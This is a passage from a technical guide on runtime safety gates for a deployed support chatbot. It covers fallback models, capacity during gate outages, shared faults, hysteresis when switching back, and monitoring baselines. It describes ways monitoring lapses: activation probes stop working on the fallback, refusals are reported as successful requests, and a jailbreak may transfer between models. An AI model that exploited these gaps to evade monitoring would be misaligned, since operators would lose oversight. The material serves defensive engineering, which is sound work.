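A less capable language model such as GPT-5.2 or Opus 4.8 isn't a trusted controller in this sense, because nobody has proved that it is safe. Routing cyber requests to such a model helps mainly because it is less able to do damage. That wouldn't help the support assistant, because a weaker model can disclose a customer's address just as easily.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises that the simple controller doesn't have to do the same job as the complex one. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent is therefore a fixed message that offers to connect the customer to a person, which is safe in nearly all cases but answers no questions.

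*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that a backup controller doesn't need its own proof if the system checks the controller's commands while running. This seems to allow a second language model as the backup, but the method depends on a precise definition of danger, such as two aircraft colliding. No such definition exists for a harmful answer, and a probe gives only a probability. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) adds that designers can't list every way a language-model agent might fail.

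Text also can't be taken back once someone has seen it, so after the assistant shows a stranger the address, no later action can return the system to a safe state.

The analogy works better for actions. Ordinary code can check that the total refunded on an order never exceeds what the customer paid, whichever model proposes the refund. If the shop waits an hour before sending an approved refund, it can also cancel a wrong one in that time. The check and the delay give the assistant something like a recoverable region, but only for refunds.

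### Spare capacity and shared faults

A fallback that handles a few flagged responses may be overloaded when the gate breaks and all traffic moves to it. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the support assistant's gate sends about 109 responses a day to the fallback, or 4 or 5 an hour. In an outage, that rises to more than 4,000 an hour. If the fallback is human review at 30 seconds a response, the shop would need about 35 reviewers. Anthropic advises developers to give the fallback model enough capacity for the refusals they expect, because otherwise fallbacks turn into refusals when traffic is heavy.

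The failure can also be hard to notice. Anthropic's API reports a refusal as a successful request, so an alarm that counts server errors won't go off. Anthropic recommends counting refusals and fallback answers separately and raising an alarm when the two numbers diverge.

A backup is also less useful if the same fault can disable both it and the gate. Suppose the gate and its backup are each unavailable for 0.5 per cent of requests. If their failures are independent, both are unavailable for 2 or 3 of the support assistant's 100,000 daily requests. If a shared network causes a fifth of each system's failures, both are unavailable for about 100 requests a day.

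Besides a network, two models may share chips, serving software, a system prompt and a customer database. Anthropic's serving bugs in 2025 affected several Claude models, so switching between them wouldn't have reliably avoided the bugs. Models from the same developer may also have similar training and be vulnerable to the same jailbreak, but the operator has to measure the overlap for each pair. The operator can run known attacks against both models and count how many of the attacks caught by the main model's gate succeed against the fallback.

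The last fallback should therefore depend on as little as possible. A fixed message stored on the shop's website still works when every model server is down.

### Switching back

An overloaded gate can cause a cycle in which the system moves traffic to the fallback, the gate recovers because it has no traffic, and the returning traffic overloads it again. Customers then get answers from two models that may handle the same request differently. Each switch also takes extra computation, because the new model has to process the conversation from the beginning.

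Control engineers have the same problem. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can make a machine unstable. The traditional Simplex architecture avoids this by never switching back. Phan and colleagues use hysteresis, which means making it harder to switch back than to switch away. They return control to the original controller only when the machine is well inside the safe region, or when a simulation shows that another switch won't be needed soon.

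For the support assistant, the operator might switch to the fallback when more than 5 per cent of checks time out over a five-minute period. The operator could then send the gate copies of live traffic, without using its verdicts, and return to the gate once timeouts stay below 1 per cent for ten minutes. Without these copies, the gate would have no checks to time out, so the operator couldn't tell whether it had recovered.

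After a block, there is reason to keep the conversation on the fallback model, because its content would probably trigger the same block again on the main model. On Anthropic's API, later requests in the conversation go straight to the fallback model for about an hour if the developer keeps fallback turned on. In the apps, the fallback model stays selected until the user changes it.

### The fallback model needs its own baseline

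The main model's probes and SAE don't work on the fallback model's activations, so switching to the fallback ends activation monitoring unless the operator has trained new ones for it. A guard that reads text can serve both models, but if it fails, both lose that protection.

The fallback also needs its own feature statistics, but its live traffic provides little data for them. At 109 responses a day, a feature that fires in 4 per cent of responses would fire in about four a day. These responses are also unusual, because the gate flagged the original answers. A baseline built from them would not match the ordinary traffic that the fallback would receive during an outage.

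The operator can solve both problems by running the fixed test prompts on the fallback every day and sending it copies of a random 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. The copies produce 1,000 responses a day, which customers never see. Every stored record should also name the model that produced it. Otherwise, an hour of records from the fallback could look like drift in the main model.
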